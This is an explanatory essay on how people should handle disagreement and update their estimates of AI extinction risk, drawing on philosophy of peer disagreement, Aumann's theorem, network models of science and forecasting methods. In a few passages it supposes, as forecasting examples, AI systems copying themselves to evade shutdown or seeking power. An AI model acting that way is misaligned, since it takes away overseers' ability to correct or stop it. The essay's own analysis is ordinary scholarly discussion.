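The opinions have to be independent, though. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths that hold because of what words mean and truths that depend on the world. Most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it, as did the leading thinker there. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Someone counting opinions on the question should treat many of those philosophers as repeating their teachers.

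Kelly is probably right that the better reading of the evidence deserves more weight, but this advice is hard to follow. In the 20% and 80% case, both people think they have read the evidence correctly, so telling whichever of them is right to move less does not help. Kelly answers that people have some sense of how well they have reasoned, which is more convincing for a short proof than for a forecast of extinction. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, sceptics and worried researchers had two months to look for each other's mistakes, and neither side convinced the other that it had found one.

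### More than one middle

Suppose you accept the equal weight view, and you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% while a peer puts it at 40%. The average of the two probabilities is 21%. You could instead average the odds, which are 1 to 49 for you and 2 to 3 for your peer, by multiplying them and taking the square root. That gives about 0.117 to 1, or a probability of about 10%. Statisticians call this averaging the log-odds, because it gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Giving both estimates equal weight doesn't settle which average to use. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) describes several difficulties in turning the view into an exact rule.

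The log-odds average is much more sensitive to extreme answers than the ordinary average. If you had said 0.01% instead of 2%, the ordinary average would have fallen only from 21% to 20%, but the log-odds average would have fallen from 10% to 0.8%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the log-odds average zero, whatever the other answers were.

The order in which you average and update can also matter. Suppose you and your peer learn of a result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If you have already averaged to 21%, you should both go to 52%. If you each update first, you go to 7.5% and your peer to 73%, and the average is 40%. You both have the same evidence in either case. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) finds a problem of this kind in a framework that Elga proposed.

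Averaging log-odds avoids this problem and gives 32% in either order. But the averages for separate periods don't sum to the average for the whole century. Suppose your 2% consists of 1% for a catastrophe before 2050 and 1% for one between 2050 and 2100, while your peer's 40% consists of 10% and 30%. Averaging log-odds gives 3.2% and 6.2% for the two periods, which sum to 9.4%, whereas averaging the totals gave 10.4%. The ordinary averages are 5.5% and 15.5%, which sum to 21%, as they should.

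Which average is better depends on why you disagree. If one of you has read the evidence perfectly and the other has made a mistake, and you can't tell which, then 2% and 40% are equally likely to be right and the ordinary average, 21%, is better. If both numbers are rough impressions of the strength of the evidence, and either could be too high or too low by some factor, the log-odds average, 10%, makes more sense. The second case seems closer to how people arrive at a probability of extinction, but nobody can check this. Someone who promises to meet a peer in the middle could therefore keep that promise by moving to either 10% or 21%.

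### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree*, by the economist Robert Aumann (1976), seemed to show that two reasonable people cannot keep disagreeing. It proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a credence before any evidence comes in, and a posterior is a credence afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

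Suppose you and a colleague both think a claim is 50% likely, and then each of you sees a private clue. Yours favours the claim by 4 to 1, so you go to 80%. Hers counts against it by 9 to 1, so she goes to 10%. When you tell each other these numbers, you can each work out how strong the other's clue was. Combining the two clues gives odds of 4 to 9, so you should both say 31%.

The proof starts with all the ways the world might be that are compatible with what is common knowledge between you and your colleague. You can divide these into groups according to what you might privately know. Your credence in the event has to be the same in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. The event's probability across the whole set is an average of its probabilities in the groups, so it equals your credence. Your colleague can divide the same set according to what she might know, and by the same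 reasoning that probability also equals her credence. Since you share the same priors, your credences must be equal.

People with separate evidence should pool it instead of averaging their conclusions, and the answer need not lie between their original numbers. Suppose you and a peer both start at 1%, then find separate evidence that moves you to 2% and your peer to 40%. Your evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and your peer's has a ratio of about 66. Combining the two ratios takes you both to about 57%.

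The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), write that honest disagreement is impossible according to this theory, but they also point out that the theorem needs strong assumptions. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four that Aumann uses in his proof but does not state in the theorem. It must be common knowledge that the two people share a particular prior, that both update by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that neither ever updates on something false. Lederman shows that if any one of these is weakened in a natural way, two people with the same prior can have different credences even when each credence is common knowledge.

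In arguments about AI, several of these assumptions clearly fail. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration started from different worldviews, so they did not share a prior. People in the debate suspect one another of motivated reasoning, so they don't assume that everyone updates correctly. Some also update on false claims, as did anyone who believed that every unexpected chess move in a test was a hack. When two people still disagree after a full exchange of views, the theorem implies that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one or who is at fault.

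### A rule that tells people to doubt it

The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson points out, and able philosophers reject it, so anyone who holds it should be less sure of it. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, illustrates the difficulty with Connie, who is 99% sure that people should conciliate, and Steadman, a peer who is equally sure that they should be steadfast. After arguing with him, Connie follows her own rule and drops to about 50%. But she now thinks there is a 50% chance that the steadfast rule is correct, which would have left her at 99%. If she weights each rule's advice by her confidence in that rule, she should go back up to about 75%. That makes her trust conciliation more, so she should come down to about 62%, and so on until she settles near two-thirds.

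Connie at least ends up with a definite answer. A more serious worry is that the rule contradicts itself. Suppose someone follows it and moves from 2% to 21% on AI risk because a peer disagrees with her, then discovers that many philosophers reject the rule. The rule now requires her to trust it less, which seems to mean going back towards 2%, but it also still requires her to stay at 21%.

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that conciliatory views fail unless they exempt beliefs about how to respond to disagreement. He compares this exemption to a consumer magazine always ranking itself first among consumer magazines. The magazine has to do this to be consistent, although it looks like cheating. If it ranked a rival first, it would be telling readers to ignore its own advice about toasters whenever the rival's was different.

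Christensen objects that Elga's exception would require people to be completely certain of one difficult piece of philosophy, although their reasoning about it is no more reliable than their reasoning about anything else. His own reply is that the original objection would rule out too much. If you think about a complicated question for ten minutes, and then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have studied it for a long time and independently reached the opposite answer, surely you should become less confident. Yet you could also meet a crowd of smarter people who reject *that* principle, so the objection would refute it too. Christensen concludes that sound principles of reasoning can conflict. Sometimes you can't fully follow both the principle of taking evidence of your own mistakes seriously and the principle of keeping your beliefs in line with what you think the evidence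 supports.

Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, replies that philosophers will dispute any such defence, so conciliationists can't rely on it by their own standard. He thinks they should give up the view, though he accepts that his argument doesn't show it to be false. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16am that he is probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

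Neither sceptics nor worried researchers can use the objection to justify ignoring the other side. Even on Kelly's more steadfast view, people should adjust their beliefs at least somewhat when a peer disagrees. How much they should adjust and who counts as a peer are still disputed.

### Modesty about AI

People who think about AI risk have debated a version of this question among themselves. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that on almost any question you should "pay scarcely any attention to what you find the most persuasive view" and adopt an idealised consensus of experts instead. Lewis particularly recommends this to effective altruists and rationalists. Someone who follows his advice should move towards the views of sceptical AI researchers even after finding their arguments weak, because specialists are more likely than a reader to have judged the arguments correctly.

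In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against modesty because he thinks people can use it to avoid noticing bad reasoning, including the experts' own. The review *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* summarises the book as arguing that general rules about how much to trust experts do more harm than good, and that people should ask in each case why the experts might have missed something. A share price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money from it, but a central bank that sets the wrong policy may face no such correction, so an outsider can sometimes be right. The reviewer agrees but finds the point fairly obvious, and has not encountered the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks.

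Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree partly about a matter of fact. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a reader suggests that Lewis thinks effective altruists are mostly too confident in their own arguments, while Yudkowsky thinks they are mostly not confident enough. The results of the 2022 tournament partly support both, because the median forecast beat the typical participant's but was still too low on AI. Aaronson's admission that Yudkowsky was right about AI is weaker evidence against Lewis than it seems, because many people reject the consensus on many subjects, and the ones who turn out to be right are much easier to remember.

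Both positions are hard to apply when someone has to choose the experts. Choosing by credentials, track record or time spent on the subject produces different groups, whose median estimates of the risk are far apart.

| Reason to trust them | Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Track record | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
| Time spent on the subject | AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% |

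The estimates are not fully comparable, since the superforecasters' figure leaves out futures in which people survive but lack control. There are also reasons to doubt each group's judgment about extinction risk. Building AI and forecasting its effects are different skills, the tournament showed no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk, and many safety researchers chose the field because they were already worried.

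A modest person could give the three groups equal weight, which makes the ordinary average 10% and the log-odds average 4%. If she gives the superforecasters half the weight and splits the rest equally, the averages are 8% and 2%. If she gives the safety leaders half, they are 14% and 6%. She can therefore defend anything from 2% to 14% as deference to experts, and choosing among these figures takes the kind of judgement that modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lewis asks for an idealised consensus, but constructing one also takes judgement. To correct the safety leaders' 25% for self-selection, for example, she needs a view of how much of their worry came before the evidence.

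Yudkowsky's test gives a clearer answer, but not a very useful one. None of the three groups is rewarded for being right about extinction in 2100, so by his standard an outsider has little reason to assume any of them is right. But neither is the outsider. Bad incentives give you a reason to trust the experts less, but no reason to trust yourself more, and anyone with an eccentric theory can claim that the experts have bad incentives.

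Englander, in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, applies modesty to AI and ends up with almost no view. Englander knows of many people who are at least as smart and have thought about the subject for longer, yet still disagree with one another. Englander's own opinion also keeps changing depending on what Englander has been reading. The essay gives a 5% to 95% chance that AI will reach human level at the most relevant tasks within 10 to 40 years and, if it does, a 0.1% to 95% chance of a permanent catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a combined range of 0.005% to about 90%.

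Englander treats the choice of experts as an open research problem and suggests some ways to make progress. One is to look for relevant experts who have clearly considered the arguments against their own position, especially if they disagree with their close colleagues. Someone at Yudkowsky's own institute who agrees with him would not count for much. Another is to look for concessions. Englander thinks many sceptics, when read carefully, accept a lot of what the worried side claims, and this is partly why the upper figures are so high.

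A concession is good evidence for the point conceded, because people seldom give ground to an opponent without a reason. Checking whether someone has considered the other side is less helpful than it sounds. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration had done so and still ended far apart.

### Borrowed numbers

A person who does find someone to trust can adopt that person's number. *Dangers of deference*, an essay from 2022, accepts that people often have to do this, but lists many problems with it. The most basic is that people who adopt an opinion without the reasons behind it can't tell how new evidence should change it. Ana and Ben, the two sceptics described earlier, both started from 4% but reacted very differently when an AI proved a famous theorem. A student who had taken the 4% from either of them wouldn't know how to revise it after the proof. She could ask again, but until she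 did, she might be defending an estimate that the person she trusted had abandoned.

Deference also makes a community's opinion less informative. Someone who copies the consensus adds a voice but no evidence, which is how information cascades begin. The essay adds that people who expect to defer have less reason to look for new information. They may also adopt a view that the trusted person never held. To reassure investors, the head of a company might say publicly that a product is safe, and an admirer might take this as a sincere estimate. If people choose whom to trust by seeing whom others trust, a few people can gain enormous influence without anyone having checked their reasoning.

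Complete independence is not realistic. To estimate when AI will match human researchers without relying on anybody, a person would have to learn machine learning, build her own tests and ignore every existing forecast. After years of work, her estimate would probably be worse than the average of the forecasts she had ignored. Kelly's mathematician would also be wrong to ignore a whole profession. A reader of *Dangers of deference* commented that delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. That may be true in medicine, but people disagree about which thinkers are mainstream on AI risk.

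It therefore makes sense to defer on most things and to say so. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, from November 2025, says the least respectable course is "to defer and pretend that you are not deferring". Someone who says "I think AI alignment is hard" sounds like an expert. The essay suggests saying instead that all the experts whose writing makes sense to you think it is hard, but that you haven't tried it yourself. The listener then knows that you have only judged whose writing makes sense.

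The essay also suggests that people challenged to defend a view they borrowed from an expert can name the expert and invite the challenger to argue with that person. They should be able to say what would make them stop trusting the expert, such as a visible mistake in the main argument or a history of plausible claims that proved false. A student who can't follow the technical dispute about AI can still notice whether her favourite forecaster admits mistakes.

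### Giving two numbers

People who have looked into a question for themselves can put a number on both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view, which also allows for what everybody else thinks. Commenters on *In defence of epistemic modesty* find this distinction very helpful, though they use slightly different terms, such as "credence by my lights" for the independent impression.

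Suppose nine colleagues have separately put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and your own study leads you to 40%. You regard them all as peers, so you average all ten estimates and get 13%. If you announce only the 13%, a newcomer who averages the ten announced figures gets 10.3%. Your study should have raised her estimate by three percentage points, but it raised it by only 0.3, because your 13% already included your colleagues' estimates and she counted them again. If you say "40% on my own reasoning, 13% once I allow for my colleagues", she can use the 40% in her average and get 13% too. She can also ask you what you saw that the others did not.

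Reporting impressions separately from all-things-considered views lets people be modest without hiding their own conclusions. A worried student in a sceptical department can report an impression that the risk is 40% without implying that her colleagues are unreasonable, and a sceptic at an AI safety organisation can report 1%. If both gave only their all-things-considered views, each group would look more united than it is.

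Separating your own impression from other people's views is hard in practice. Few impressions are really independent, because even a careful researcher takes METR's measurements on trust and learns from her colleagues which ideas to find absurd. If she has known for years that they put the risk at 10%, she can't easily work out what she would have thought without knowing that.

Other people can also confuse the two numbers. A journalist may report that a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, although she would bet at 13%. Survey designers usually ask for one probability without specifying which kind, so a median of 5% may combine some people's own conclusions with other people's guesses about what their field believes. In the discussion under Lewis's essay, a defender of modesty accepted that double counting is still a difficult problem, but thought it did little harm while most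 people were not modest enough to cause it. That answer is reasonable for the general public, but less reassuring for a small community whose members read the same forecasts, admire modesty and often tell each other their probabilities.

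## Can a field gain from stubborn members?

Philosophers usually write their advice about modesty for individuals who want true beliefs. A research field also needs people who keep testing ideas that most others doubt. If every member quickly adopted the consensus, there might be nobody left to discover that it was wrong. Some philosophers have therefore argued that stubbornness, though a fault in a single thinker, can help a group reach the truth.

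### How four researchers lose the better treatment

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Their credences that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both researchers get slightly disappointing results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

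When the four share their results, everyone multiplies their odds by 2/3 twice. The most hopeful researcher falls from 66% to 46%, and the others end up lower still, so all four now use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by doing so, and they never discover their mistake, even though nobody has reasoned badly. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would have fallen only to 56% and would have tried the new treatment again.

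Zollman then simulated groups that kept testing and sharing results until everyone had dropped the new method or was more than 99.99% sure it was better. He compared three networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also connected to everyone else, and in a complete network everyone sees everything. Cycles found the better method most often and complete networks least often, but complete networks were much faster. Sparse links help because a run of unlucky results discourages only the few people who see it, while the rest keep testing.

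Strong initial opinions have the same effect in a later version of the model. Suppose one researcher starts as if she had already seen one success and one failure, and another as if he had seen 100 of each. Both expect the method to work half the time. After ten trials with only three successes, her estimate drops to 4/12, or 33%, and his to 103/210, or 49%. He will keep testing through a bad run that would make her give up. A group of people like him can share all its results without settling too soon. But if stubborn people also hear little from one another, they may still disagree after 10,000 rounds.

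### One-sided people in a group

Confirmation bias can also keep a group testing for longer. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, simulated agents choosing between options that succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. In each round, every agent tries their preferred option 1,000 times and reports the number of successes. Agents always accept their own results, but they accept a colleague's with probability

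λᵗ,

where λ is how probable the result seemed to them beforehand and t is the strength of the bias. When t is zero, they accept everything. When t is 0.5, they accept a result to which they gave a 10% chance only 32% of the time. As t rose from 0 to 0.75, more groups ended up agreeing on the better option, though they took longer to agree.

This bias is stronger than it looks. For these options, even the most likely number of successes in 1,000 tries has a probability of only about 2.5%. When t is 0.5, an agent would ignore that result about 84% of the time, even though it is exactly what she expected. Part of the benefit may therefore come from agents taking in less information, as they do in a sparse network. This is probably not the full explanation, because the benefit also appears when agents consider only which option a result favours. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk also found, in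 *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, that confirmation bias helped groups in a separate model.

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. Someone who favours one option easily finds its advantages and its rivals' faults, and if opponents do the same for their own options, the group covers the whole question with less effort. According to Discover's *Is Reasoning Built for Winning Arguments, Rather Than Finding Truth?*, this works as long as people are biased mostly when producing arguments and not when judging them.

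The Wilson Quarterly (2011) reports one of the studies behind this theory. People working alone got about 10% of the answers right on a hard logic test, while groups got 80%. The groups probably did more than copy whoever already knew the answer. If one person in ten can solve a problem alone, a group of five has only a 41% chance of including such a person, and a group would need about 15 people to reach 80%.

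The evolutionary part of the theory is disputed. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* objects that Mercier and Sperber have not shown why it would be an advantage to convince others of what you already believe. The benefit to groups does not depend on the evolutionary claim, but it requires people to recognise a good answer when they hear one. That is easier with a logic puzzle than with a question about extinction, on which the adversarial collaboration of 2023 settled little. Many discussions of AI risk also take place among people who lean the same way, so everyone looks for arguments on the same side.

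### When the benefit disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the network simulations under many more conditions. It found that sparse links help only when the question is very hard, with few researchers, little data and two methods that are almost equally good. Zollman had set the methods' success rates at 50% and 50.1%. At those rates, the better method succeeds fewer than 500 times in 1,000 trials about 46% of the time. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. The advantage vanished at 52.5%, where the better method has only about a 5% chance of succeeding fewer than 500 times in 1,000 trials.

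Larger fields also gain less. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, complete networks found the better method 99.12% of the time and cycles 100%. But the complete networks took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the cycles.

Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to withhold data when data are scarce. They would rather have researchers be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or require stronger evidence before dropping a theory. Their criticism therefore applies more to sparse networks than to stubborn people. But stubbornness also helps little when a question is easy, because the group would seldom have gone wrong anyway.

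Stubborn people can also divide a field permanently if they distrust those who disagree with them. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) simulates agents who trust a colleague's evidence less the further the colleague's credence is from their own. Suppose Jill's credence in a theory is 40%, and she thinks an experiment is equally likely to give a favorable result, which would raise it to 60%, or an unfavorable one, which would lower it to 20%. Ian, whose credence is 60%, reports the favorable result. At one setting of the model, their 20-point gap leaves her 80% sure that his report is true, so her credence rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If someone at 90% had reported the same result, she would have ignored the report and stayed at 40%.

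Agents who disagree learn less from each other, so the gap between them can grow and reduce their trust further. Across all the conditions O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of groups agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on a mistake and 50% split into lasting camps. They warn that these figures depend on the settings they chose. A permanent split occurs only if some agents ignore others' evidence entirely. Otherwise the group eventually agrees, and Gabriel and O'Connor found the same for confirmation bias.

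O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides treat patients, read the same studies and want to help. But those who believe in chronic Lyme suspect their opponents of serving industry, and are regarded as quacks in return. People in the AI debate who call warnings a "grift", or think a whole website is at the peak of "mount stupid", are close to this kind of distrust.

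It is hard to find a real example of a field that lost a good theory by sharing results too widely. The usual example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, an American specialist, reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. In the standard story, this persuaded doctors to drop the theory, which was correct, for about thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language articles from the decade before Palmer's study. They found 145 that mentioned acid as a possible cause and only four that mentioned bacteria, so doctors had largely abandoned the theory already. They add that when a mistaken study spreads widely, more people have a chance to notice the mistake. They conclude that the models have shown only that such a loss is possible in science.

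### Does AI risk fit the models?

The models apply best to choices between research methods. A researcher who tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network learns whether their method works on that network, and if everyone abandons the method, nobody collects that evidence.

The case for stubborn members applies less well to AI timelines. Forecasters get regular feedback from benchmarks and METR's measurements, whatever they believe. Zollman points out that the problem he describes would not arise in the same way if researchers were passive observers, because news about an abandoned idea could still reach them. A field that expected AGI in 2060 would not need a stubborn minority to produce next month's test results, though it might need one to take them seriously. Slow agreement also does more harm if AGI is close, since the field may not have time to settle the question before AGI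 arrives.

In the simulations, a long run of results brings opposing camps together. Extinction can't be tested repeatedly, so no such run will bring together a camp that puts p(doom) at 1% and one that puts it at 50%. The models therefore give no reason to expect that stubbornness about p(doom) will lead a field to the truth.

Researchers can also go wrong when they have data. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who could judge theories only by the data they had collected. The simulated scientists consistently overrated their own theories, especially when the world they were studying was complex. Communities that copied the most successful-looking theories dropped bad theories but explored less and missed better ones. This is a reason to value researchers who do not copy the leading view, but the simulated scientists who did not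 copy also overrated their own theories.

### Who gets remembered

Neural networks are a popular example of persistence in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others worked on them for decades while most AI researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. This history is fairly close to Zollman's model, because only people who kept building neural networks could show how well the networks worked on faster computers.

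The early believers in AI risk are a harder case. Yudkowsky and a few others kept warning about it when most academics thought the subject fringe. Researchers have since tested some of their worries in experiments, and AI has become very capable, as the early believers expected. But nobody knows yet whether it will cause extinction, so their success in keeping the question open does not show that their credences were right.

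Stubborn people who were wrong are much easier to forget than those who were right. Louis and Dubova mention N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that dozens of physicists reported detecting. Suppose 100 researchers each defend an unpopular idea for twenty years and five of them are right. If historians write about all five but only one of the other 95, their readers will think that stubborn people are right five times out of six.

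It can also be hard to tell which stubborn members are right. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, and the authorities fined him for it. Even now, Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited* says only that he "may have discovered" the cause of ulcers.

### Working on an idea without being sure of it

A researcher can persist with an idea that she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose ten researchers agree that approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 30% chance. Each researcher working on the right approach has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody solves it is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 62%. If three of them work on B instead, the chance rises to 0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 70%. Those three should still believe that B has only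 a 30% chance of being right.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this arrangement the division of cognitive labour. He thinks science encourages it by rewarding whoever succeeds first, which makes neglected ideas more attractive. Zollman finds it somewhat impure to work on a theory one believes is false, and proposes sparse networks as an alternative. But the three researchers can work on B without deceiving themselves or anyone else.

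Zollman's agents always use the method they think better, so they keep testing a method only while they remain confident in it. Rosenstock and colleagues describe another model in which agents sometimes try the option they think worse. Cycles did better than complete networks when agents did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. If people are willing to test ideas they doubt, a field can share evidence freely without abandoning those ideas too soon. As in the other models, the effect faded when the problem was easier.

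Radomski and colleagues cite an argument that the bacterial theory of ulcers was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because an earlier study had stressed the importance of a different stain for finding the bacteria. A doctor who thought acid was the more likely cause could still have repeated Palmer's study with that stain.

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated agents who worked with two theories of burning at once: that it releases a substance called phlogiston, and that it takes up oxygen. The agents tracked what they would expect if each theory were true and, separately, how likely they thought each theory was. Half the agents measured gas, which hardly distinguished the theories, and half measured changes in weight, which favoured oxygen. When the two groups shared only what they expected under each theory,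 those measuring gas kept favouring phlogiston. They came to favour oxygen when the groups also shared how likely they thought each theory was.

People who disagree about AI can also separate how likely they think a claim is from whether they investigate it. A sceptic who sees only a 5% chance that AI systems will seek power can still work out how power-seeking systems would behave, and design a test of the claim. A worried researcher can do the same for the claim that AI systems will remain tools.

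Many people would find it hard to spend twenty years on an idea they think has a 10% chance of being right, and someone who sounds certain may attract money and students more easily. Funders could help by paying for several lines of work without asking applicants to believe in them. They would also have to decide when to stop, since Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a field varied can also delay agreement on a theory that works. The field can use a persistent researcher's experiments whether her credence is 10% or 90%, but if she says 90% when her evidence supports 10%, newcomers may adopt her estimate.

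## How can you update on a question that cannot be tested for decades?

Someone who estimates the chance of human extinction by 2100 will get no result for decades, whereas a researcher who persists with an unpopular idea eventually gets results from her experiments. The person making the estimate can still check whether her probabilities are consistent with one another, and decide now which earlier events should change them. Forecasters have several methods for this, but nearly all the evidence that these methods work comes from questions that resolve within a year or two.

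### Today's credence must equal tomorrow's average

Suppose you put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. You think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and evade shutdown, and that this would raise your estimate to 30%. If they find nothing, you must fall to 5%, because the two results have to average out to your present view, as they did for the sceptic waiting for AI to solve a great problem. In general, for a claim U and a possible sign C,

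P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If you expected your credence to average 15% after the tests, you would already have good reason to set it at 15%.

You can still know which way your credence will probably move. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her credence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the expected change is zero.

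The rule also limits how much you can expect a credence to grow. You can consistently give at most a 50% chance that your credence will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk from AI at 0.00002%, or one in five million. To be consistent, he had to be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence would ever raise his estimate to 0.2%. The same limit applies to extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance that their credence will ever fall to 99%.

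### Worry that people can see coming

Carlsmith noticed that each time a company released a better AI model, many people became much more worried about AI, even if they had expected models to improve. If they knew that such a model was coming and that it would frighten them, they should have been more worried already.

His example is GPT-6, which was then several versions away. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and you would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But a distant model does not feel frightening, so you might say 10% without thinking about GPT-6. Or you might do the calculation but guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise your estimate only to 20%, which gives 18%. If GPT-6 then turns out to be as smart as you expected, your estimate will jump to 50%.

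In principle, someone could make money from this mistake. While you still expect to reach only 20%, you agree to sell them a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. The ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. This looks like a good deal because you expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you by then. But when GPT-6 arrives and is scary, you value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30.

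Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of someone building advanced, goal-directed AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe once such AI existed. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be far more frightened than his estimates implied.

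You can check your own estimate this way by picking a development you think is likely and imagining in detail that it has happened. Write down the credence you would then have, do the same for the case where it does not happen, and average the two, weighted by how likely each case is. Future fear is not always a good guide, though. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence, but he says this is a judgement call.

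Some sceptics should expect to become more worried. Suppose you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. You think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would confirm the waterfall and raise your risk to 10%, though you would still expect to survive. A person who thinks that AGI will probably arrive and will probably be safe is in a similar position. She can expect her estimate of the risk to rise slightly as AGI gets closer, but not to jump from 8% to 50% when she sees what she expected.

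Carlsmith's estimate also swings from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and sometimes the whole argument seems far-fetched. One of his readers calculated how unlikely repeated swings should be for a consistent forecaster. A forecaster at 20% can expect at most a 2/3 chance of later reaching 30%, and one at 30% can expect at most a 7/8 chance of dropping back to 20%. The chance of ten round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or less than half a percent. One explanation, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the average of estimates from several days is probably better than any one of them.

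All of this makes a person consistent, but they can still be wrong, since someone who arrives at 42% by careful averaging may have started from bad numbers. Carlsmith also warns against changing an estimate slowly just to look consistent. If the old figure was a mistake, it is better to say "oops" and drop it.

### Which signs are worth watching?

A person who wants to know what to watch for can build a conditional tree, which links nearer events to a distant outcome. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this with 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters. In interviews of about an hour, participants estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the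 best one, made it more precise and gave their new estimate if it happened. Starting from that event, they did the same for a later date, and usually for a third.

In an invented example, Rosa begins at 4%. She sees a 25% chance that by 2030 a company will have to shut down an AI system that was trying to gain power, which would raise her estimate to 8%. If that happens, she sees a 50% chance that by 2050 such systems will have killed many people while governments failed to respond, which would raise it to 14%. Under this tree, she should drop to about 2.7% if the first event doesn't happen, and to 2% if it does but no disaster follows by 2050.

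The interviewers found that people tended to suggest dramatic events that were very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ranks questions by their value of information, which takes account of how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U)),

where K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Here it is the improvement in score that someone would expect from reporting q instead of p if q is the right credence. Her score is the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

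Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. This would raise her to 28%, and its absence would lower her to 15.7%. The two values of K are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so

VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

She would gain 0.217 from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and no question could give her more. This question gives her about 2% of that, which is low but similar to the figure for the questions that the worried participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration found most useful.

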